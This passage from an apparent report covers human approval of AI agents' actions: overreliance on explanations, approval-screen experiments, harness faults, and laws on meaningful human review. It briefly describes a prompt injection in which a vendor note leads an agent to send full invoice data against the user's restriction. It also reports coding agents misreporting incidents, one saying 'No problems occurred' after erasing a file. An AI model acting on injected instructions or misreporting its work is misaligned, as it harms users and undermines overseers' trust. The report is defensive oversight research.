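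They also tried showing the case against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. This made people agree less with uncertain recommendations, but it didn't make their decisions significantly more accurate. Replacing the AI's highlights with ones chosen by a researcher didn't significantly improve accuracy either. Yet on beer reviews, 70 percent of people who saw the researcher's version said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw no explanation.

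Language models explain their answers by default, and the effect seems to be similar. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from an AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time, which participants didn't know. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, including arguments for wrong answers. The last column averages participants' accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on the questions it got wrong.

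| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help, which is probably why the wrong answers were so convincing.

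Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, people who opened at least one were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent of those who opened none. The difference may be partly due to differences between the people who chose to look and those who didn't. The sources were also mostly accurate, so they could contradict a wrong answer, whereas a fraudster's invoice and covering letter would support each other.

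Some of ChatGPT's explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83 percent of the time when it was consistent.

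Questioning the AI further did not help much. In an earlier study with 16 people, described in the same paper, participants could challenge ChatGPT as often as they liked after giving their answers, but they kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Asking the AI whether it is sure about a payment is therefore a weak check, and an approver would do better to open the supplier's record.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

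Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. An explanation that takes as long to check as the task takes to do saves no effort, so people accept the answer or ignore the AI. An explanation that makes checking much easier should lead more people to check.

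In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. For some participants, the screen also highlighted the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the line. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the AI in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no detectable difference in the small and medium ones.

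The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions such as "left, up, right" describe the same path, but people have to trace them through the maze, and these directions did not reduce over-reliance. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion, although that is a small group. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

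These results are compatible with those of Bansal and colleagues. A person still has to read a beer review to check whether the highlighted phrases represent it fairly, but she can check a path through a maze by comparing it directly with the walls. The maze experiments gave explanations an advantage, however, because every wrong path contained a visible mistake, whereas an AI's argument can be free of mistakes in reasoning and still rely on a false invoice.

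In accounts payable, an explanation such as "Harlow Print is a regular supplier and the amount is typical" is mostly persuasion. The approver would need to look up the supplier's history to check it, and it could be true even if the payment were fraudulent. A better explanation would show the invoice's account number beside the one used for the last five payments and mark the digits that differ. She could check that in seconds. Ordinary code can produce the comparison from the company's records, so it doesn't depend on the AI's description of its own work. Since most people in the Theta experiment never opened a link, the screen should show the numbers instead of linking to them.

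### Approval screens that show where a sequence leads

Even accurate details about one action may not be enough to judge it, because the harm can come from combining it with earlier ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks for permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's restriction to summary totals.

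Hossain and colleagues designed a screen that shows the user's restriction, the exact action proposed and the earlier steps. A sentence above the buttons combines this information. In this case, it states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen leaves the user to judge whether this breaks the restriction.

They compared it with three other screens, using 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Twenty people used each screen, and each person made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

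| Screen | What it shows | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | The description and the exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | The details, the user's restriction and all steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Consequence | The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

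Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of organising those facts around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the consequence screen reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95 percent credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided about 5 seconds faster with the consequence screen. They also understood the requests slightly better, though that difference, like the one in harmful approvals, could be due to chance.

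The better screens made people reject more legitimate requests, but they also helped people tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. Users of the consequence screen stopped 76 percent of harmful requests and rejected 14 percent of legitimate ones. Under the bell-curve model of signal detection, users of the conventional screen would have had to reject about 29 percent of legitimate requests to stop the same share of harmful ones.

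If the same rates applied to the invented department's 250 daily reviews, switching from the conventional screen to the consequence screen would stop about 1.5 more wrong payments a day and reject about 14 more correct ones. If each mistaken rejection cost €6, the switch would save money as long as each wrong payment cost the department more than about €56, not counting the approvers' extra reading time.

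The consequence screen also didn't help with the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Users of the log and users of the consequence screen each approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence can't explain such a chain, and propose a small diagram instead. They didn't publish their analysis plan in advance, and they describe the results as exploratory.

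Participants saw only correct consequence statements. In practice, software has to find the consequences. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor caught 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. When some records of the agent's activity were missing, it caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 with full records. An approver who has learned to trust the summary might miss the violations the monitor doesn't catch more easily than she would with a plain log. The researchers acknowledge this risk and recommend testing people with deliberately wrong summaries.

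The same monitor was more effective when it blocked actions itself. Runs with a harmful effect fell from 52 to 6 of 120 with one small language model, and from 58 to 7 with another. But each model also completed 4 fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. If software can check a rule reliably, blocking violations is therefore probably better than relying on an approver to notice them. Approvers are more useful where the monitor lacks the information to decide.

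### A worked approval screen for one payment

Suppose the AI proposes to pay Harlow Print €2,400 for invoice 118. Six days earlier, it proposed changing Harlow Print's bank account based on an emailed letter, and a clerk accepted the change. Updating a supplier's record and paying a matching invoice are each permitted, but together they may send the money to a fraudster. The approval screen below is designed to make this risk visible.

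| Part of the screen | What the approver sees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Company rule | Phone the supplier on its established number before the first payment to a new account. | Experiment |
| Exact effect | At 16:00 today, €2,400.00 goes from the company's main account to the account ending 7731. The ledger then shows invoice 118 as paid in full. | Experiment |
| Combined consequence | This would be the first payment to account 7731, which replaced account 4052 six days ago because of an emailed letter. | Experiment, uncertain result |
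| Evidence | The amounts on the invoice and purchase order, side by side. The old and new account numbers, with the different digits marked. The emailed letter. | Indirect experiments |
| Not checked | Nobody has recorded a call to Harlow Print. Nobody has confirmed who owns account 7731. | Reasonable guess |
| How to undo it | Cancel here before 16:00. After that, the company must ask the bank to recover the money, and may not succeed. | Reasonable guess |
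| Decision | "Pay" and "Don't pay" buttons of equal size. Each requires one click and one reason from a short list. | Reasonable guess |

The evidence is strongest for showing the rule and the exact effect, since harmful approvals fell from 55 to 32.5 percent as Hossain and colleagues added such facts. But they added the rule and the full history at the same time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The software should take the exact effect from the payment instruction itself, because agents can misreport what they have done. Zhong and colleagues found that coding agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent of the incidents and exploits where the agent's reaction was known. One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

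The side-by-side comparison is based on the maze experiments, which did not test payment checks. The screen leaves out the AI's written argument for paying because such arguments tend to increase agreement even when the AI is wrong. The approver could open it after recording her own view. For the largest payments, the screen could also require her to enter the amount and account from the invoice before it shows the AI's version. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce over-reliance on the AI, but not that it would improve her decisions overall.

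A list of checks nobody has done seems useful because it shows the approver what to do next. Approvers could stop reading it if it's the same on every payment, so the screen should list only the checks that matter for the current one. Here, the company's rule requires a call, so the software could disable "Pay" until someone records one.

Telling the approver how to undo the payment may help her decide how carefully to check it. In Zhong and colleagues' study of coding agents, full recovery was impossible in 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome, and recovery took substantial effort in another 29 percent. But undo instructions could also make her careless if she assumes she can always cancel before 16:00. To measure the effect, an experiment would have to compare the same screen with and without the instructions.

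Asking for a reason whether the approver pays or rejects keeps rejecting as easy as paying on this screen, although approvers may soon select the first reason on the list without reading it. This design fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that people respond to the effort each choice takes, but their experiments varied the effort of checking, not the effort of rejecting.

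## Whether approval and rejection take effect

Suppose the approver clicks "Don't pay" for the Harlow Print invoice. The software stores her decision, but the money stays in the company's account only if the code that instructs the bank checks that decision first. An approval can also fail, when the screen shows "Approved" but the payment is never sent. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for both failures in AI agents and in the software around them. Their preprint, *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, supplies most of the evidence on the subject.

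### Two obligations

Deng and colleagues require two things of a system after a person has decided. Refusal safety means that nothing the person refused takes effect, even temporarily. A refused payment that goes out on Monday and is returned on Tuesday still violates refusal safety. Bounded authorization completeness means that every approved action finishes within a set limit, provided that it is still authorised, possible and within the conditions of the approval. For payments, the limit might be the next bank run.

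The approved work that remains to be done at any moment is

P = A_latest ∖ done

where A_latest is the set of actions that the latest decision authorises, "done" is the set of actions confirmed as complete, and the sign between them means "except". If the approver accepts payments 1, 2 and 3 and the bank has confirmed only payment 1, P contains 2 and 3. If she then withdraws her approval of payment 3, P contains only 2. Confirmation has to come from the business data, so an agent's message that it has paid the supplier removes nothing from P.

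An empty P doesn't show that refusals held, so a company has to check separately that approved actions are completed and that refused actions are prevented. In Deng and colleagues' tests, a program that never acted prevented all 100 refused actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones. A program that always acted did the reverse. A company that measured only one of these obligations could give either program a perfect score.

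When the software doesn't finish an approved action in accounts payable, the usual result is a late payment. It can also be a duplicate payment, if a clerk pays the invoice by hand and the software later resumes the original. Some approved actions are protective, such as blocking a supplier whose email a fraudster has taken over. If that action gets lost, the company stays exposed while its log shows the problem as dealt with.

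### Three places where a decision can get lost

A person's approval or rejection can fail to take effect because of the model, the harness or the workflow. The harness is the program that runs the model, pauses it for approval and resumes it afterwards. The workflow is the sequence of steps from the person's decision to the action.

| Where | Test | After approval | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
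| Model | 100 situations in a simulated shop, with three models | 293 of 300 actions completed | None of 300 took effect |
| Harness (Google's ADK) | Two approvals in one message, three tasks with three models | One of the two actions lost every time | n/a |
| Harness (CrewAI) | 1,344 runs that paused and resumed | 336 of 672 actions never happened | None of 672 took effect |
| Workflow (n8n) | 59 public workflows | All 59 acted | 4 of 59 still acted |

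In the simulated shop, an AI agent proposed actions such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Deng and colleagues ran each situation twice with each model, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and checked the shop's records. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 of its 100 approved actions, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100. No rejected action took effect, but with only 100 rejections per model, the true rate at which rejected actions take effect could be as high as 3.7 percent for each.

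In five of the seven failures, the model asked for approval again instead of finishing. In one of those five, it disclosed a price difference the customer may have wanted to know about, so asking again was arguably right. In another failure, the model confused the customer's profile address with the address on an order. The completion rate was similar across a further 3,300 approvals, at 97.9 percent. Restating exactly what the person had approved raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on one set of tasks, but it didn't clearly help Claude Haiku 5.5.

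The models could lose approved work because they had to issue the action themselves after approval. In Sohail and Haider's design, the application holds the exact action at the approval gate, then runs it with its own code, which should prevent such losses.

That design still depends on the harness. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes an experimental confirmation feature in its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, and says each reply should carry the ID of the request it answers. Deng and colleagues tested ADK on three tasks with two cancellations each and approved both. When the approvals arrived one after the other or in separate messages, both cancellations went through. When a single message contained both approvals, only one cancellation went through, in all three tasks and with all three models. An "approve all" button might well send its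 approvals in a single message.

CrewAI, another toolkit, can save a paused process and resume it when the person answers. In the tests, it kept the approval and the business data but not the information that the approved step still had to run. This happened where parallel branches meet or where the process chooses its next step. After Deng and colleagues repaired a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions completed. The runs reused 42 proposals, and the loss of exactly half the approved actions before the repair suggests a fault that always occurs in some configurations and never in others. The loss rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many approvals a company using CrewAI would lose.

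The 672 successful rejections are also weaker evidence than they seem, because software that never resumes a step can't carry out a refused action either. A rejection is informative only if the same action would have gone ahead after an approval. The OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph didn't have these problems and completed the approved work in all valid comparison runs.

The harness also has to interpret the answer correctly. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* explains that a person can reply in free text, which a language model sorts into outcomes such as "approved" or "rejected". If the person presses Enter without typing, the process uses a default outcome. Most of the guide's examples default to revision or rejection, but one defaults to "approved". For payments, buttons are safer than free text, and a blank reply should never count as approval.

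The workflow failures are the most alarming because the software went ahead with actions a person had rejected. Deng and colleagues selected 100 of 5,606 public workflows from n8n, a tool for linking applications into automated workflows. They ran the steps after each approval request twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and intercepted requests to outside services. Fifty-nine workflows allowed a fair comparison, and four of these failed. After a rejection, three still issued requests to send a customer a reply, queue a video for production or publish a social media post, because they never checked the person's answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch but wrote "Approved" in the status field, an error fixed by changing that word. Checking only that each workflow contained an approval step would have missed all four failures.

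A workflow builder can easily let an action run after a reviewer has rejected it. According to Elastic's *waitForApproval*, declining a request in its workflow software completes the approval step successfully, so later steps still run unless the builder makes them depend on the answer. n8n's built-in review for AI tools has a safer default, since clicking "Deny" cancels the action, according to n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools*. An unanswered request should also stop the action. Elastic's approval step fails if nobody answers within 24 hours or another limit set by the builder, and the design in *Right to History* (2026) treats a timeout as a rejection.

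### Approvals that outlast their conditions

An approver accepts a payment based on the circumstances she can see, which may change before the payment goes out. Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated bank transfers in Agno, a toolkit for AI agents. Agno's *User Confirmation* describes how the toolkit pauses an agent before a sensitive action until someone approves or rejects it.

The user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Suppose, with invented amounts, that the account holds €10,000, the reserve is €5,000 and the transfer is €4,000. The transfer would leave €6,000, so it meets the condition. If another authorised payment of €3,000 settles first, the transfer would leave only €3,000 and break the condition. In all four runs of this kind, with each of the three models, the software made the transfer anyway. However, there were only four cases,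 and Deng and colleagues had to adapt the procedure for two of the models.

In another test, the user sent a follow-up message withdrawing one transfer and approving a different one. When the user had first approved the old transfer, Agno executed it before processing the message, again in all four runs with each model. The withdrawal existed only as text in the conversation, and the stored approval was still active. Payment software therefore needs a "withdraw" button that cancels the stored approval.

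*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) calls a genuine but outdated approval "authentic yet stale". It proposes rechecking, immediately before the action, whether the authority behind the approval still holds, whether the approval has been revoked or already used, and whether it covers the action. The software in *Right to History* goes further by repeating all the original checks on the action, because permissions may have changed during the wait.

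*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that blocks a supplier after someone has approved the supplier's invoice. The paper's software ties each approval to the state of the data at the time, sets an expiry and lets the approval be used only once. It marks the approval as used before the action starts, so a crash halfway through can't lead to a second payment on the same approval.

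The software also has to check the reserve and make the payment as a single operation. If two approved transfers of €4,000 each are waiting on the same €10,000 account, each passes the reserve check on its own. If the software checks both before making either, both go out and leave €2,000, even if the required reserve is higher.

Checks can also be too strict. If any change to a supplier's record cancelled an approval, a new phone number would send the payment back to the approver and add to approval fatigue. It seems better to check only the few facts that matter, such as the bank account, the amount, whether the supplier is blocked and whether the ledger already shows the invoice as paid. Ordinary code can do this in a fraction of a second.

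A company may want to reuse an old approval for a new case that looks the same. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with records of past decisions, skipping a review only when the recorded context matched an earlier case. On machine-translated text, this skipped 16.8 percent of reviews, and in about a third of those, the reused decision differed from the one the person had made. Some of these differences probably reflect taste in wording. In accounts payable, however, an exact match is a warning sign, because a second invoice with the same supplier, number and amount is probably a duplicate.

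### When the software reports success

A payment that passes every check can still end differently from what the approver accepted. In Zhang and colleagues' invoice example, an approved database update marks the invoice as paid, but an automatic database rule also creates a notification that nobody approved. The update still returns a success message. Conversely, if a payment service receives a request but its reply is lost, software that treats the missing reply as a failure may pay twice.

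To test for such problems, Zhang and colleagues introduced faults such as missing steps and altered values into 12 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. The faults produced a wrong result in 117 runs. A conventional workflow, which undid its work only when a tool reported an error, saved all 117 wrong results. Zhang and colleagues' software compared the changed data with the approved outcome before saving anything, and it rejected all 117. It also saved the correct result in all 36 runs without a fault. The researchers designed the faults and specified the correct outcomes themselves. The perfect score therefore mainly shows that the comparison works when someone can state the correct outcome in full, as they fairly easily can for a supplier payment.

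Software can inspect a change to the company's own database before making it permanent, but it usually can't inspect a bank payment until the payment has happened. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow three results: the outcome matches the approval, differs from it or remains unknown. An unknown result should block any further attempt until someone has checked the bank statement. If the bank supports it, giving every attempt at the same payment the same reference number also lets the bank recognise a repeat.

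### A paired test on two payments

Deng and colleagues' counts show that these faults exist but don't measure how common they are. The team chose situations that seemed likely to cause trouble, and their shop and bank were simulations. Each harness result applies to a particular software version, and the developers may have fixed the fault since. A company would also probably adapt a public n8n workflow before using it. The results are therefore a poor forecast for any particular department, but the method is easy to copy.

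Suppose the invented department tests its software on a copy of the system with a test connection to the bank. The AI proposes payment A, €1,150 to Harlow Packaging, and payment B, €1,900 to Harlow Print. The approver accepts A and rejects B. After the next bank run, a tester checks the ledger entries and the payment file that the test bank received, rather than the approval screen.

| What the ledger and test bank show | What it means | What to examine first |
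|---|---|---|
| A paid once, B unpaid | Both obligations met | Nothing |
| Neither paid | The approval got lost, and P still contains A | Whether the software tried to pay A after the approval |
| Both paid | The rejection had no effect | Whether the payment step depends on the answer |
| Only B paid | The software probably swapped the answers | Whether each answer carries its own request's ID |
| A paid twice | The software repeated an approved payment | What the software does when the bank's reply is late |

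The tester then restores the original data and repeats the test with A rejected and B approved. This second run checks that B went unpaid in the first run because it was rejected, and not for an unrelated reason such as a missing purchase order. The tester should read individual entries as well as balances, because the balance is unchanged if the software makes a rejected payment and then reverses it. She should also compare the ledger with the bank's file, since the software may write incorrect entries to the ledger.

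If the result is wrong, Deng and colleagues suggest tracing the decision forward through the records to the first point where they no longer match it. If the AI never requested the approved payment, the fault is in the model or in the information the software gave it. If the AI requested the payment but the software never sent it, the fault is in the harness.

The pair is worth repeating under the conditions that caused failures in the published tests. The approver can send both answers in one message, answer after the software has restarted, or withdraw an approval before the bank run. The tester can also block Harlow Packaging after its payment has been approved. A should then stay unpaid, and someone should get a message explaining why.

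A fault that always occurs under one of these conditions will appear the first time that condition is tested. Detecting random losses takes many more runs. If a system lost 2.3 percent of approved payments at random, as the models did in the simulated shop, a test of 20 approved payments would show no losses about 62 percent of the time. The department would need to test about 127 approved payments to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one loss.

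### What each approval should leave on record

Many approval logs contain little more than a name, a time and the word "approved". Bindschaedler and colleagues object that such a log doesn't identify what the approval covered, so payment code can't use it to decide whether a particular payment may go out. In their design, the code must find a matching approval record before it acts, and any change to the approved item invalidates the record. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* recommends keeping together the evidence, the proposed action, the person who decided, the deadline and what the software executed.

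The record below combines these recommendations with the need for expiry and single use.

| Field | Entry for payment A |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay €1,150.00 to Harlow Packaging, account ending 2086, for invoice 204, with a digital fingerprint of these details |
| Evidence | Copies of the invoice, purchase order and account comparison as the approver saw them |
| Decision | Approved at 10:42, with the reason she selected |
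| Approver | Her login, her role and the permission that allowed her to approve |
| Rules in force | The version of the approval rules that set the €333 threshold |
| Validity | One use, until 16:00 tomorrow, if the account is unchanged and the supplier isn't blocked |
| Effect | Paid at 16:00, with the bank reference and ledger entry |

A payment's fingerprint is a short code calculated from the payment details, and the code changes if anyone alters the amount or the account. This matters because an attacker or a software fault can cause the software to execute a different action from the one the approver saw.

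Existing tools record only part of this. CrewAI's standard feedback record holds the output the person saw, their reply, the outcome and the time. It has no dedicated field for the person's identity or what happened next, although developers can add their own data. Elastic's approval step records who responded. But it can also send approval links through Slack, which people can use without signing in to Elastic's software, so the recorded name may be weak evidence of who clicked. Elastic advises against using these links for actions that are hard to reverse.

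Bindschaedler and colleagues compared their design with several agent and workflow tools and found that none provided all of the design's checks as standard. They tested the design by reconstructing records from 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions, not by running it in a company. None of those decisions came with proof of the reviewer's credentials. The researchers also acknowledge that a valid record doesn't show that the decision was right.

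An approval record is useful only if nobody can alter it undetected. In Seck's system, each log entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company should regularly store the latest one somewhere that person can't reach. The software also limits each review to a fixed list of stages and raises an error on any attempt to move a review outside them.

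Rejections need the same record as approvals, including what happened afterward. For payment B, a person or a system should confirm after the bank run that no money left and enter "not paid". Without that entry, an auditor can't distinguish a payment that the company refused from one that it approved and then lost.

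## What the law counts as a human decision

Even if a record proves that a named person approved an action, the law may not treat the decision as hers. Several laws give people extra protection when software alone makes an important decision about them. A company could easily avoid those laws if it only had to add someone who clicks "approve", so legislators, courts and regulators have had to settle how much that person must do.

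These laws protect individuals, so they have little bearing on the invented department's payments to other companies. They would matter if the same company used a similar approval screen to reject job applicants, refuse insurance claims or dismiss staff.

### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

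Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees in a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained how qualified the reviewers were, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before removing them. A company in Uber's position therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did, not just a log of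 their names. In related rulings on the same day, the court ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to tell drivers more about the automated decisions that affected them.

The EU Court of Justice closed another loophole in Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that gives lenders scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method in general terms but argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the applicant would be unable to get an explanation, since the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

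An AI's proposal can therefore be the legal decision even though it has no effect until someone acts on it. This matters to any company that buys applicant rankings or fraud scores from a vendor. The court did not say how heavily a lender has to rely on a score for the score to count as the decision, although the German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost everyone with a poor one. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show heavy reliance, since even careful approvers in the invented department would accept about 94 percent of proposals. A lender would have a better defence if it could show that its staff had lent to some applicants with poor scores and recorded their reasons.

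### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK had the same Article 22 until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new provisions, in force since February 2026. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can specify in regulations that certain kinds of involvement do or don't qualify.

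The UK wording resembles that of the EU guidelines, but it has less effect on what a company may automate. A UK company may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about the decisions and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The tighter restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British employer that fails the test has usually neglected these safeguards, whereas an employer in the EU may have had no right to automate the decision.

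### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the system as well as the individual decision. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring, dismissal and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

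Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other high-risk systems could comply while giving people only a limited time to veto an action before it goes ahead, as at level 6 of Sheridan's scale. But Article 22 of the GDPR also applies, so a company can satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still make an unlawful automated decision.

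Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which few statutes mention. Awareness is probably a weak remedy, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

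### California's rules

California has three overlapping sets of rules. Regulations from its Civil Rights Council have applied anti-discrimination duties to automated employment tools since October 2025, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Those duties still apply when a person makes the final choice.

The state's privacy agency has a more detailed test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If nobody does this, the business must notify people in advance, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses have until January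 2027 to comply.

The newest rule is SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, partly because the privacy agency's rules already covered some of the same issues (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That version would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

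Under the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision, and it may not use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. On request, it must describe the employee's own data that the system used.

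The reviewer's finding is unusually powerful, because the employer can't simply overrule it and use the output anyway. The standard of corroboration is weaker, because the law's text also allows the reviewer to use the data that produced the output. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* summarises the law as requiring a manager to support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews.

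Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker because his scanner recorded too few items. A manager opens the scanner log, sees the same low count and corroborates the recommendation. If the scanner was faulty, the log contains the same error that led to the recommendation. To find it, the manager would have to ask the worker or his supervisor, or count the packed boxes. The law permits such checks but doesn't seem to require them.

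Employers may also dispute whether the corroboration duty applies to them, since the law doesn't define "primarily relies". A manager could describe a score as just one factor among several. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts that litigation will test this gap. The law partly deals with it by putting the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

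The final law limits enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Earlier drafts, listed on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let workers sue for damages. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, but a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

### Four shared criteria, and where the laws differ

Taken together, these rules mostly call for a person who has the authority to change the result, is competent to judge it, has access to the relevant evidence, and actually considers that evidence before deciding. The EU guidelines and California's privacy rules come closest to stating all four conditions, while the other rules only imply some of them.

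These requirements overlap with the conditions for effective authority, but none of the laws clearly requires that the approver have enough time or a workable alternative to accepting the AI's proposal. The "support" that Article 26 of the AI Act requires might include both. Under the other laws, a shortage of time matters mostly as evidence that nobody considered the case.

| Rule | What the person has to do | Consequence if she does too little | Status in October 2026 |
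|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Review the decision meaningfully, with authority, competence and all relevant data | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies | In force |
| UK Act of 2025 | Take a meaningful part in the decision | The company owes safeguards, and faces tighter limits if it used sensitive data | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversee the system, with competence, training, authority and support | The provider or user breaches the Act | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
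| California privacy rules | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result | The business owes notice, an explanation and often an opt-out | Businesses must comply by January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Corroborate the output | The employer may not use the output | Applies from July 2027 |

The laws also cover different technology. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data, however simple. The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and SB 947 covers processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. A fixed list of rules written by people could fall outside both the AI Act and SB 947, even if an employer used it to dismiss thousands of workers.

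### Cigna's bulk denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system used by the health insurer Cigna. Cigna keeps a list of accepted tests and treatments for particular conditions. When a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial and a company doctor signs the denial.

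According to internal documents the reporters reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Former employees said the doctors never opened the patients' files, and one described clearing 50 claims in 10 seconds.

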